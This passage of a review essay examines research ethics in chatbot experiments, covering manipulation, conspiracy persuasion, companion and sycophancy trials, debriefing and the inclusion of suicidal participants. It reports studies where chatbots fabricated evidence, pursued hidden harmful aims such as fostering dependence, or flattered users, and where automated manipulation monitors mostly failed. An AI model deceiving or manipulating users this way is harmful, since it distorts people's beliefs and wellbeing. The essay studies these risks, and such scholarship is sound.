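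The paper leaves to future work the study of highly personalised techniques that exploit vulnerable people, as well as the fields of mental health, companionship and romance. These topics cover nearly everything that distinguishes a crisis case. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, DeepMind's public summary of the research, King (2026) says the company is still working out how to ethically test higher-stakes conversations, such as those about deeply held personal beliefs. She also warns that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

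That warning is important, though it appears only in brackets. According to King, DeepMind has set a provisional danger threshold for models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour in ways that lead to severe harm, and it uses evaluations like this one to test its models for harmful manipulation. The participants stood to lose only a few dollars, so deciding what the results imply about severe harm takes a judgement that the experiments cannot supply.

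### Arguing people into a conspiracy theory

An invented supplement keeps the false belief out of the participant's real life. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) instead used conspiracy theories that people had already heard of. The paper reports four studies with 3,996 American adults, each of whom named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued for or against it, and in three of the studies its instructions allowed it to invent evidence.

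Short conversations were enough to change participants' beliefs. Participants sent four or five messages on average, and the median conversation lasted between five and ten minutes. In the first study, which used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed, belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the chatbot argued for it and fell by 12.1 when the chatbot argued against it. The ordinary GPT-4o produced much the same result. One participant began 49% confident that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behaviour and ended at 99%.

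The fourth study compared four newer models. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory instead, so belief fell by 14 points among the people it was instructed to convince.

The consent form warned participants that information in the study might be inaccurate, and nobody hid from them that they were talking to an AI. Afterwards, everyone whom the chatbot had tried to convince of a theory read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information and confirmed that they understood this. They then talked to a second chatbot, which had the transcript of the first conversation and was instructed to rebut each false claim in it. An ethics committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology judged all four studies exempt from full review, presumably as benign behavioural interventions.

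One worry about the invented protocol is that honest consent might make people discount what the chatbot says. These participants had read the warning in the consent form and still moved by 13.6 points. The study had no unwarned group for comparison, so the warning may have weakened the effect, but it did not eliminate it.

The researchers admitted only people who rated their theory between 25 and 75 and whose own description of it sounded undecided. They did this to make the comparison fair, since firm believers and firm sceptics differ in many ways besides the belief. The results therefore don't show what happens when a chatbot agrees with somebody who is already convinced, which is closer to what happened to Allan Brooks by his second or third week.

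Two further choices show that the duty not to harm extends beyond the participant. Costello and colleagues wanted to know whether people would spread the theories but did not want to cause anyone to post a falsehood, so they asked participants to write mock social-media posts and rate how likely they would be to share them. In the third study, they told the chatbot to use only accurate arguments, and its power to promote a theory fell by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points. An ethics committee might well ask for such an instruction, but a team that agreed to it would be studying a much weaker hazard than it intended.

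In the first three studies, the researchers gave the correction only to people who had heard the case for a theory. But in the first two, the chatbot that argued against the theories was also allowed to invent evidence, and another AI system that fact-checked its supporting claims in the first study rated about 12% of them false. The people who heard that chatbot probably left with more accurate conclusions, some of them based on fabricated reasons. The researchers fixed this in the fourth study by giving the correction to both groups, and the gain in accuracy persisted.

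### A chatbot with a hidden motive

Neither experiment had much to do with asking for personal help, which is how many conversations in crisis cases develop. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) came closer in *The Hidden Puppet Master*. They recruited 1,035 people in the United States and Britain, who each chose an everyday request for advice and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges. The requests concerned money, work, privacy, health and relationships, and one was "I feel lonely and like I have no one to talk to."

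Depending on the group, the chatbot had no hidden aim, a helpful one or a harmful one, and only some groups' chatbots received personal information about the participant. A harmful aim might be to make the user dependent on the chatbot, extract data or sell something. Participants rated a statement related to the request before and after the conversation. For the request about loneliness, the statement was that AI can provide emotional or mental health support.

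Ratings moved by almost 16 points on average, counting movement in either direction. This average combines people who moved with the chatbot's aim and people who moved against it, and it includes groups in which the chatbot had no hidden aim, so it doesn't measure the effect of manipulation. The typical signed change was close to zero, with a standard deviation of about 22 points, so individual reactions varied widely.

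Shen and colleagues treated the study as authorised deception and had an institutional review board's approval. At the end they told participants the chatbot's hidden aim, let them ask questions, and gave them contact details for the researchers and the board. The team also left out self-harm, illegal activity and severe coercion to reduce the risk to participants, and acknowledges that the results may therefore underestimate manipulation when more is at stake.

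The researchers also tested existing automated methods for detecting manipulation, and almost none could identify the conversations that changed people's minds. The best, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14 with the size of the change. Together with the DeepMind result on manipulative tactics, this suggests that automatically monitoring the chatbot's words would be a poor safeguard in a longer or more intense study, so researchers would need to monitor the participant.

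### Did ethics keep the conversations short?

The DeepMind team and Shen and colleagues both say they kept the stakes low for ethical reasons. None of the three teams gives ethics as the reason its conversations lasted only a few minutes. The exemption for benign interventions favors short studies, but research on political persuasion suggests a simpler explanation.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., *Science*, 2025) reports a set of large experiments on what makes a chatbot persuasive. According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary, the amount of factual information in the replies mattered more than tailoring the message to the individual or using a larger model. Such experiments have to compare many versions of a chatbot, and the differences between versions may be small.

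Small differences take a lot of people to detect. The formula for crisis rates in the invented protocol has a counterpart for average ratings. If ratings change with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and two versions differ in their average effect by $\delta$, each group needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

If $\sigma$ is 22 points, as Shen and colleagues observed, and the difference to detect is 2 points, $n$ is about 1,900 people per version. Comparing ten versions would therefore take 19,000 people. With one ten-minute conversation each, that is about 3,200 hours of paid time. If people had to come back every night for a month, it would be about 95,000 hours, before allowing for dropouts. That expense is reason enough for researchers to choose a single ten-minute conversation, even if no ethics committee objects to a longer study.

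Political persuasion experiments also don't need long conversations to answer their research question. A voter may well ask a chatbot a question or two and then close the window, so a brief exchange is a fair model of that use. It is a poor model of a crisis case, but these experiments aren't designed to explain delusions. Month-long chatbot trials do exist, so length alone does not rule out a study.

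Ethics clearly explains why these experiments leave out the intense and dangerous subject matter of crisis cases. It may also explain why none of them specifically studied vulnerable people. The conversations seem to have been short more because of cost and the research questions than because of ethics.

### Does debriefing undo the effect?

All three teams relied on debriefing, and the conspiracy experiment depended on it entirely. But debriefing may not fully undo a false belief. In 1975 the psychologists Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked people to tell genuine suicide notes from fake ones and gave them scores unrelated to their performance. Even after the researchers explained that the scores were invented, people given high scores tended to rate their own ability higher than people given low scores did.

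The usual explanation is that people given a score look for reasons why it should be true. Someone with a high score may recall that she has always been a good judge of character. After the researchers withdraw the score, those reasons still support the belief. Ross and his colleagues found that a fuller debriefing, which described this process to participants, worked much better than the announcement alone.

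The correction in the conspiracy experiment fits that lesson, since the second chatbot rebutted each false claim. In the first study, belief fell by 19.2 points after the correction, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second, it ended 3.2 points below its starting level. The participant who had reached 99% belief in the chemtrails theory finished at 10%. Everyone received both the written disclosure and the conversation, so Costello and colleagues cannot say how much each contributed.

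This is good evidence that a careful correction can reverse the effects of ten minutes of persuasion, at least in the short term. It does not show that debriefing is safe in general, for four reasons.

Participants gave their final rating immediately after the correction, so nobody knows what they believed a month later, when they might have remembered the vivid claim and forgotten the rebuttal. The correction's effect may last, because the correction is itself a conversation against a conspiracy theory, and Shen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Costello in which such conversations changed beliefs durably. But the people in that experiment had not just heard a chatbot argue for the conspiracy theory.

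The figures are also averages. In the first study, about 7% of those who heard the case for a theory, nearly 40 people, moved towards it by 40 points or more. A committee would want to know what happened to those people afterwards.

The conversations that promoted one conspiracy theory also had side effects. They raised belief in other conspiracy theories that nobody had discussed, and they raised trust in AI by about half a point on a seven-point scale. The researchers measured both effects only before the correction. A rebuttal of claims about chemtrails might not undo a slight rise in general suspicion.

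Finally, the second chatbot was instructed to rebut false claims, so its corrections may miss true claims that mislead. Even in the conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theory rose by 5 to 12 points, depending on the study. The persuading chatbot selected suggestive facts and left out the context.

Shen and colleagues did not measure whether the changes in their study lasted, and the DeepMind team took no ratings after the debriefing. In these experiments, then, debriefing has passed one fairly demanding test, which involved brief conversations, undecided people and a rating taken immediately.

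### Beliefs that cannot be taken back

A researcher who induces a false belief is in effect borrowing the participant's judgement and promising to return it. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often the promise fails and on what happens when it does. Suppose $N$ people talk to the chatbot, a share $q$ of them come to hold the false belief firmly, and a correction works for a share $c$ of those. The number who go home with the belief is

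$$N \times q \times (1-c)$$

With 500 people, $q$ at 7% and $c$ at 95%, that is about two people. A committee could reasonably accept this if the belief is about the trails behind aircraft. But two people who believe that their family members are impostors, or that they have a divine mission, could lose their marriages or their lives, and a committee could not accept that risk to gain knowledge that doesn't benefit the participants.

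For the beliefs in crisis cases, $c$ is unlikely to be close to 95%. Psychiatrists ordinarily define a delusion as a fixed belief that does not give way to contrary evidence, so if an experiment produced one, debriefing would fail to correct it. Debriefing might even make things worse, because a person who has come to believe that powerful people are hiding the truth could easily see a researcher who says that none of it was real as part of the cover-up.

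Consent is not enough to keep participants safe. A volunteer can agree to a risk and still leave at any time, but the right to leave protects her only while she can judge whether things are going badly. If a chatbot damages her judgement, she loses much of that protection, and she may feel better than ever while it happens.

Only beliefs that are false or harmful, and that participants acquired solely for the research, need to be reversible. Surgeons do irreversible things to consenting patients every day, but those patients expect to benefit. For the same reason, nobody thinks researchers need to reverse the effects of a chatbot that talks people out of a conspiracy theory or persuades parents to have a child vaccinated.

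A committee has to find the risks reasonable before the study begins, so it needs some estimate of $c$, not just the possibility that a belief might be reversible. The responsible way to get an estimate is to start with beliefs that hardly matter, correct them, and ask the same people again after a week and after several months. If the corrections hold, a slightly stronger belief or a longer conversation becomes easier to justify. The conspiracy experiment could have been a first step of this kind if its participants had answered the question again a month later.

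## How long and how emotional have consented chatbot trials been?

Ethics committees have approved chatbot experiments that last for weeks and deal with people's private troubles. In one of the largest, about a thousand British adults talked to a chatbot about their health, careers and relationships every weekday for a month. But no trial described here comes close to the month that Allan Brooks spent with ChatGPT, and ethics review explains only part of the difference.

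### A month with a friendlier chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied how regularly using a chatbot that behaves like a friend affects people. The team, mostly from Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, recruited 2,028 adults to match the British population in age, gender and race. The participants talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single session, then answered a follow-up survey after a month without the chatbot.

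The chatbot was a version of Llama, a model that its developer, Meta, lets other people modify. The researchers could have told it in words to be friendly, but participants can talk a chatbot out of such instructions. They used a steering vector instead, which is a list of numbers added to the model's internal calculations as it writes. They trained the vector on thousands of pairs of replies, one warm and one distant, until adding it made warm replies more likely and subtracting it made distant ones more likely. If $a$ is the model's internal state partway through its calculations and $v$ is the vector, the steered model continues from

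$$a' = a + \lambda v$$

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five doses, set by a number $\lambda$ between −1 and 1. At $\lambda = 1$ the chatbot joked, expressed feelings and claimed to have had experiences of its own. At 0 it was ordinary Llama, and at −1 it was formal and cold.

They also randomly assigned half the participants to choose from 25 emotional and personal topics and the other half to debate British policy. A third random assignment determined whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, which made little difference to most outcomes.

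Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on the same scale and put the median 2025 model at $\lambda = 0.28$. Participants in the trial became most attached to the chatbot at a dose of 0.5, which made it only somewhat friendlier than the chatbots people already use. They found the chatbot less appealing at the full dose.

### Separation distress, emotional health and belief in AI consciousness

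Every Friday, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over. People with relationship-seeking chatbots ($\lambda$ above zero) averaged 6 points higher on this measure of separation distress than those with relationship-avoiding ones. Sadness rose by about 2 points a week across all groups, mainly because of the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. At the end, 44% chose to stay and say goodbye to the chatbot for no extra pay.

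Meanwhile, the novelty wore off. In the first session participants rated the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Kirk and colleagues compare this to addiction, in which people can go on wanting something that they like less and less. They found that 23% of participants grew sadder about the endings over the month while enjoying the conversations less. They then calculated a number needed to harm, a measure from epidemiology:

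$$\text{NNH} = \frac{1}{R_1 - R_0}$$

Here $R_1$ is the share of exposed people who show the pattern, and $R_0$ is the share in the comparison group. The researchers compared people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking chatbot to people who discussed politics with a relationship-avoiding one. The NNH was 11, so the pattern was about 9 percentage points more common in the first group.

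"Harm" is a strong word for this, because the main analysis counted any upward trend in sadness, however slight. About 68% of participants had one. A participant could qualify by becoming slightly bored with the chatbot and slightly sorry that the study was ending.

Relationship-seeking chatbots had almost no average effect on emotional health, a combined score for depression, anxiety and general wellbeing (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations). People who discussed emotional topics ended the month 0.06 standard deviations worse off than people who discussed politics, roughly the difference between the 50th percentile and the 48th. The emotional conversations may not have caused harm, because compared with the single-session group, people who discussed politics had improved and people who discussed emotional topics had stayed about the same. Kirk and colleagues suspect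 that the emotional group missed out on a benefit, though they stress that they did not randomly assign people between the two studies.

The results on belief in AI consciousness best show why duration matters. After a month, people with relationship-seeking chatbots scored 4.9 points higher out of 100 on questions about whether AI is really conscious and has feelings. In the single-session study, the difference was 0.9 points, which could easily be chance. A team that ran only the short study would have concluded that a friendly manner doesn't affect this belief.

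One weakness of the comparison is that the single-session group answered these questions a month after their one conversation, so a single session may have changed the belief briefly before the change faded. The effect after a month was also modest, and most participants still thought that AI was not conscious. The belief of Etienne Brisson's uncle, who became convinced that a chatbot was sentient, had changed by much more than 5 points.

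### How the researchers protected participants

The Oxford Internet Institute's ethics committee and a review process at the AI Security Institute approved the trial. During every conversation, participants could press a "Report Harm" button that ended the session and alerted the researchers, but they pressed it only for technical problems. The button, like the right to leave, protects only people who can tell that something is going wrong. Participants received a debriefing with educational material every week and a longer one at the end, and 93% said they had enjoyed the study.

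Before assigning anyone to a chatbot, Kirk and colleagues excluded people who failed attention or engagement checks. In the main text, they mention no exclusion for mental illness and no rule for stopping the whole trial early, but the full ethics procedure is in a supplement. All participants filled in a short depression and anxiety questionnaire at the start, which is described in the main text only as a way to measure change. The trial had about 2,000 participants chosen to resemble the general public, so it almost certainly included some people with depression.

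Kirk and colleagues point out that they studied the general population, and that reports of mental-health crises indicate ways vulnerable users could come to outright harm. They do not offer their results as reassurance about these users.

### Assigned chatbots and freely chosen hours

The researchers in the Kirk trial fixed the length of the conversations, but Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) set only a minimum in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. The team, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI, asked American adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and let them continue as long as they liked. An institutional review board approved this. The researchers watched for extreme use but saw none. The 981 people who finished averaged 5.32 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged just under 28 minutes.

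The team randomly assigned participants to chat by text, with a neutral voice or with a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. The personal prompts were gentle, such as a request for help reflecting on what the participant was most grateful for.

People assigned to the expressive voice used the chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day and those assigned to the neutral voice for 5.6, compared with 4.4 minutes for those assigned to text. Fang and colleagues report that, for the same amount of daily use, people with either voice were less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people with text, by about 0.1 points on a scale from 1 to 5. People who had personal conversations became slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent than those who could talk about anything.

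These comparisons are weaker because they hold daily use constant. The voice led people to talk for longer, so if longer use increases dependence, the comparisons leave out part of the harm the voice does. Random assignment supports comparing everyone given a voice chatbot with everyone given a text one, but it doesn't guarantee that people in the two groups who talked for the same time are otherwise alike.

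The most alarming findings are correlations with heavy use. Participants who chose to spend more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. Fang and colleagues adjusted for each person's scores near the start, so the result isn't simply that lonely people chat more. But someone whose relationship ended in the second week might well become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more, and the adjustment would not account for that. The associations are also small. An increase of one standard deviation in daily use went with 0.03 more points of loneliness on a four-point scale.

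The trial also cannot show whether using ChatGPT is better or worse than not using it, because every participant used it. Average loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

The researchers enrolled 2,539 people, but the results include only 39% of them. Some dropped out, and the team excluded others for missing three days in a row or writing too little. The results would therefore omit anyone who quit because the conversations were upsetting, and a study of harm needs to follow those people. In the Kirk trial, 91% of those who began the conversations reached the final session.

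### Replika against word games

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or, as a control, to play word games such as Wordle. Replika is an app that people use as a friend or romantic partner. Both groups did their activity for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks.

The two groups did not differ detectably in loneliness, social health or how they thought their daily task was affecting their relationships. Replika users felt a greater need for company and support after one week and after two, but the difference had disappeared by the end. Four weeks later, among those who answered a follow-up survey, 22% of the Replika group had used Replika again after the study, while 62% of the other group had kept playing word games.

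The trial also shows that ethics review does not always keep vulnerable people out. Princeton's review board approved it, and the researchers asked about mental-health conditions but did not exclude people who had them. Of the 78 Replika users who finished the trial, the researchers classed 31 as vulnerable, based on those answers and measures of loneliness, self-esteem, social health and neuroticism. The vulnerable users did not report greater effects on their social lives than the others did. This is mildly reassuring, but 31 people are too few to reveal an uncommon reaction, and the users themselves judged how the chatbot was affecting them.

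Some of the precautions made the conversations less realistic. For security, Guingrich and Graziano asked participants not to tell Replika anything sensitive or identifying, which would rule out a large part of what Adam Raine wrote to ChatGPT. But they did not set topics, and they asked for permission to collect the conversations only at the end, so that people would talk more naturally. This meant nobody was reading the chats as they happened.

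The same paper describes two longer studies by other researchers. In a five-week trial led by Mohit Chandra, 149 people either used a chatbot for social and emotional conversation every day or carried on as usual. The chatbot users became more attached to it but not more dependent on it. Another team followed 28 fairly new Replika users for 12 weeks without assigning them to groups.

### Experiments with sycophantic chatbots

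None of these trials was designed to test sycophancy, but the Kirk trial changed it as a side effect. The model's sycophancy score rose from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest when the researchers tested their steering vector over a slightly wider range of strengths than they used with participants. Some participants therefore spent a month with a considerably more agreeable chatbot than others. The chatbot's warmth and its claims to have feelings also changed, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of agreement.

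*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) is closer to a direct test of the crisis cases, but it involved ordinary adults, everyday problems and milder outcomes, such as time spent with other people and satisfaction with it. The researchers randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a challenging one, a neutral one or none. The three chatbot groups had 12 conversations over three weeks, each about a personal problem that the participant picked from 16 prompts.

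*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) suggests that candid consent forms need not spoil a trial of a sycophantic chatbot. All 2,610 people in the analysis talked to a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as reasonable and morally acceptable. Some saw no label, and others saw one of three banners, including one that warned that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. For the same reason, an ethics committee shouldn't count a warning as much of a safeguard for participants.

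Researchers can also use a puzzle to study one suspected mechanism outside its dangerous setting. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, did this with a classic psychological task. Participants see the numbers 2-4-6 and have to guess the rule that produced them. Many guess something like "even numbers that go up by two", but in this version the rule is just that all three numbers are even. After each guess, a chatbot shows three more numbers that fit the true rule.

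Suppose the chatbot always picks a set that also fits the player's guess, such as 8-10-12. Let $h$ be any possible rule, $d_0$ the first set of numbers and $d_1$ the next one. A perfectly rational player who believes that the chatbot is picking sets fairly will update her confidence in each rule from $p(h \mid d_0)$ to $p(h \mid d_0, d_1)$. Batista and Griffiths prove that when the chatbot draws its examples from the player's own guess, then on average, over all the guesses that players might make and the examples they might get,

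$$E\big[p(h \mid d_0, d_1)\big] = p(h \mid d_0)$$

Such players therefore get no closer to the truth as a group, even though each grows surer of her own guess. If the numbers run from 1 to 20, only 8 three-number sequences consist of even numbers rising by two, while 1,000 consist of even numbers in any order, repeats included. If 8-10-12 had come up by chance, it would be 125 times as likely under the narrow rule as under the broad one. The player's reasoning is sound, but the chatbot chose the example to fit her guess, so she learns nothing about the rule from it.

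In the experiment, 557 people played three rounds with a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. Among those shown random sets of even numbers, 29.5% found the rule and confidence fell by an average of 57 points out of 100, presumably because most people saw their first guess refuted. Among those whose chatbot was told to confirm their guesses, 8.4% found the rule and confidence rose by 9.5 points. Results were similar for the ordinary chatbot, which had no instructions about which examples to choose: 5.9% found the rule and confidence rose by 5.4 points. Contrary to prediction, deliberately contradicting people's guesses did not lead significantly more of them to find the rule than confirming their guesses did. Of the people shown random numbers, 16% left before giving a final rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses were confirmed, which may have distorted the comparison of confidence.

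The experiment gave an ethics board little to worry about, because the typical participant spent 5.4 minutes on the task and a false belief about a number puzzle is harmless. It is valuable because the mechanism doesn't require loneliness, illness or a wish to be right, so it could operate in someone with an apparently healthy history, like Brooks. But Batista and Griffiths caution that the task is abstract and the stakes are low, and they don't know whether the effect extends to deeply held beliefs. Being too sure about even numbers is also very different from having a delusion. If ordinary chatbots routinely have this effect, as the experiment suggests, something else must explain why so few of their users end up like Brooks.

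### How far approval has gone

Even the month-long trials involved little conversation time. Twenty conversations of five to ten minutes total 1.7 to 3.3 hours. The average participant in the MIT and OpenAI trial spent about two and a half hours with ChatGPT over four weeks, and the heaviest user spent about 13. Brooks had been talking to ChatGPT for eight hours when he asked whether he was crazy.

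Ethics review did not impose that limit on the MIT and OpenAI trial, whose participants were free to talk all night. They didn't, probably because most people who are paid to use a chatbot have little reason to continue past the required five minutes. Researchers can't easily induce the absorption that kept Brooks at the keyboard, and longer compulsory sessions would not necessarily produce it.

Published trials show that ethics committees have accepted several weeks of daily use, personal topics, chatbots that flatter or act like friends, and adults with mental-health conditions who happen to be in the sample. The trials cannot show exactly where committees would refuse, because refused studies rarely lead to papers. The trials in the table enrolled only adults, and none set out to recruit people in crisis, although trials of chatbots as treatment have enrolled psychiatric patients. The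 trials fall furthest short of the crisis cases in emotional intensity. Participants mostly picked a topic from a menu or answered a prompt, and could drop a subject the next day if it upset them.

In the table, dashes mark missing details.

| Study | Participants | Duration | Emotional content | Exclusions | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 UK adults, plus 1,506 with one session | 5–10 minutes each weekday for 4 weeks | Half discussed personal problems from a menu, half politics | Failed attention or engagement checks | Harm button, monitoring, weekly and final debriefings |
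| Fang and colleagues | 981 US adults who finished, of 2,539 enrolled | 28 days; average 5.32 minutes a day | A third had gentle personal prompts | Not fluent in English; later, missed sessions or surveys | Watch for extreme use, mental-health resources |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults | At least 10 minutes a day for 21 days | Free conversation with a companion chatbot | Approval rating below 95% on the recruitment site | Advice not to share sensitive information |
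| *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* | 1,400 US adults | 12 sessions over 3 weeks | Personal advice on topics from a list | – | – |
| Batista and Griffiths | 557 adults | One session; median 5.4 minutes | None; a number puzzle | None reported | Harmless task |

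## May people at risk of suicide or psychosis take part in experiments?

Yes, and some already do. Psychiatric researchers have advertised for adults who had thought about suicide in the past week, sent patients with delusions into surroundings likely to make them anxious, and given people with schizophrenia a drug that briefly worsened their symptoms. Many other trials exclude such people, and ethics committees closely examine those that admit them. But a diagnosis alone rarely settles whether a study can go ahead, and the expected effect on participants matters more.

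### How often trials exclude suicidal people

*How the risk of suicide and non-suicidal self-injury is assessed* (Hudson, Read-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 randomised trials of depression treatments for people aged 18 or under. In 49 of them (55%), researchers excluded young people because of a risk of suicide or self-harm, most often active suicidal thoughts, such as those with an intention or a plan. But suicidal thoughts are a symptom of depression, and the review cites estimates that 38% to 50% of adolescents with major depression have them repeatedly. A trial that excludes these patients can't show whether the treatment works for them.

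It is unclear how many people are excluded for suicide risk, because only 23 of the 49 trials with such a rule reported a number. Five of the 23 turned nobody away, while four excluded more than 10% of the people they screened, in one case 37%. The other 40 trials didn't list suicide risk among their reasons for exclusion, which could mean that they admitted suicidal teenagers or that they had a rule but didn't report it. Three of the 89 trials deliberately recruited adolescents with suicidal thoughts.

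Adults face similar exclusions. *Antidepressants and Suicide Risk*, a review of drug trials, notes that they usually exclude acutely suicidal people. *Single-session dialectical behavior therapy skills training versus relaxation training* (Ward-Ciesielski, Jones and colleagues, 2016) reports that even among about 50 randomised trials that measured suicide as an outcome, more than a third excluded people at high risk.

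Researchers often exclude people at risk, but no rule requires them to. *Clinical Trial Evidence on Suicide Risk Assessment and Prevention Strategies* examined eight completed studies from the US trial registry. All eight enrolled adults at elevated risk of suicide, several recruited people with acute suicidal thoughts, and the largest had 18,882 participants.

### The argument over placebos

The usual argument for excluding people at risk is that someone in danger should get treatment, and a placebo is not treatment. In *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide*, Nugent, Ballard and colleagues (2019) quote other specialists who wrote that placebo trials with suicidal people are "generally considered unethical", and disagree with them. All four work at the US National Institute of Mental Health, where they study suicidal patients, so they have relevant experience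 but also a stake in the answer.

They argue that people in a control group give up less than it seems. When they wrote, the US drug regulator had approved only one medicine for reducing suicide risk, and only for people with schizophrenia. Ordinary antidepressants can take weeks to work, while the average American hospital stay after a suicide attempt lasts 5.6 days. Trial participants also get a thorough examination and frequent contact with staff, which many would not get elsewhere. If researchers keep excluding suicidal people, doctors have to treat them with therapies tested on people who were not suicidal.

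Nugent and colleagues also argue that excluding people at risk doesn't keep suicide out of a trial, because suicidal thoughts come and go, and someone who has none at the first interview may have them a month later. They cite a pooled analysis of antidepressant trials with 19,639 depressed patients, which recorded 130 suicide attempts and 19 suicides. The rates did not differ between patients who took the new drug, an established one or a placebo.

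This last argument proves less than they suggest. Exclusion could prevent many suicides in trials without preventing all of them. And if most of those trials excluded the patients in greatest danger, their results can't show that a placebo would be safe for those patients. The argument does show that every trial of depressed people needs a plan for suicidal crises, whoever it admits. Nugent and colleagues add that removing anyone who reports suicidal thoughts gives participants a reason to hide them.

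Researchers in later trials avoided the dilemma by treating every participant. In the two ASPIRE trials, published in 2020 and 2021, about 450 depressed adults with active suicidal thoughts and some intention of acting on them received a hospital stay and standard antidepressant treatment. Researchers also gave them either esketamine, a fast-acting antidepressant, or a placebo, so the comparison measured only what esketamine added to that care.

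Nugent and colleagues take a relatively permissive view, but they would still exclude people who cannot give valid consent, people in imminent danger, and anyone researchers suspect the study may significantly harm, even if that person wants to take part. The last exclusion would rule out many direct tests of a harmful chatbot.

### What ethics committees fear

In a 2015 survey that Nugent and colleagues cite, 65% of ethics committee members worried that suicide research might make participants more suicidal. For *Ethical concerns in suicide research* (2021), Barnard, Dempster and colleagues interviewed 15 chairs of Australian university ethics committees or their delegates, most with more than ten years' experience.

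None of the 15 saw suicide as a reason in itself to demand changes to a study. They wanted a sound research question, someone on the team who knew about suicide, and a specific plan for what would happen if a participant became distressed. It made little difference to them whether participants would meet a researcher in person or fill in an anonymous survey. One said their committee had encouraged researchers to take on higher-risk studies because the knowledge was important.

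Several respondents thought that lay committee members worried more than academics about the mere mention of suicide, and some said that members drew on their own experiences and feelings when discussing an application. Committees gave extra scrutiny to research involving schools and young people. One respondent's committee was more comfortable with people volunteering for a study about suicide than with people coming across a question about it halfway through a general questionnaire.

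That distinction matters for chatbot research because someone who signs up for a month of friendly conversation has not agreed to talk about suicide, but may well do so during the study. The Australian committees also had more trouble with general mental-health studies than with studies of suicide, because the researchers had often thought less about the danger. Computer scientists running their first emotional chatbot trial would be in a similar position.

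These interviews probably make committees look more helpful than they usually are. Barnard and colleagues approached 44 committees, and 14 never replied. The 15 people who took part may have been more interested in suicide research than most, and 14 of them were researchers themselves. Matthew Nock, a Harvard psychologist who studies suicide, chaired the university's review board for six years. In *Ethical Challenges in Suicide Research with Matthew Nock, PhD*, a podcast from the American research-ethics organisation PRIM&R, he says colleagues elsewhere have told him that their boards refused to allow such research.

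In *Doing the Right Thing*, Karl Andriessen, one of Barnard's co-authors, proposes that committees instead compare the risks and benefits of including suicidal people with those of leaving them out. Committees would then have to justify exclusion too. This seems a useful correction, because a committee that refuses a study will never hear from the patients its results might have helped.

### Does asking about suicide make people suicidal?

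Most of the evidence suggests that talking about suicide does not put the idea into people's heads. In one of the best tests, Madelyn Gould and her colleagues randomly assigned students in American schools to a questionnaire with or without questions about suicide. Students who were asked about suicide were no more likely to report suicidal thoughts afterwards. *Identifying Ethical Issues in Mental Health Research with Minors Adolescents* reports that the questions also did not harm students with depression, drug problems or a previous suicide attempt, who were if anything less distressed than similar students in the comparison group.

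In 2018 Blades and colleagues pooled the results of 18 studies in which participants were exposed to suicide-related content. After exposure, suicidal thoughts fell slightly, by 0.13 standard deviations, and the odds of suicidal behaviour were about 29% lower. These reductions do not prove that exposure helped, because people who join a study at a bad moment often feel better later anyway. But these results would be unlikely if exposure did serious harm on average.

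People at high risk also seem able to read about suicide safely, if the material is written with care. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* describes an Austrian trial with 266 adults who had recently had suicidal thoughts or made an attempt. Each read an article by a person who had been through a suicidal crisis, an article by an expert, or an unrelated article. The personal story slightly reduced readers' risk scores for at least a week.

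Averages can hide a bad reaction in a few people. Nock's team measures how fast participants respond to suicide-related words and pictures. The team finds no average increase in distress, but the task upsets some participants. The researchers therefore warn participants in the consent form and let them stop at any time.

These studies show that an ethics committee need not forbid the topic, but they don't show that chatbot conversations are safe. A researcher who asks a question and listens to the answer isn't urging anyone to do anything, whereas the fear in Adam Raine's case is that the chatbot encouraged him. The studies also can't show what happens when a chatbot agrees with a suicidal person over many nights.

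### A trial for people who were suicidal that week

Ward-Ciesielski and colleagues wanted to reach suicidal people who were not seeing a therapist, because most people who die by suicide have had no contact with mental-health services in the year before their death. Between 2012 and 2013 they advertised in the north-western United States for adults who were currently suicidal, using radio, newspapers and the internet. Participants had to have had suicidal thoughts in the past week and no mental-health treatment in the past month.

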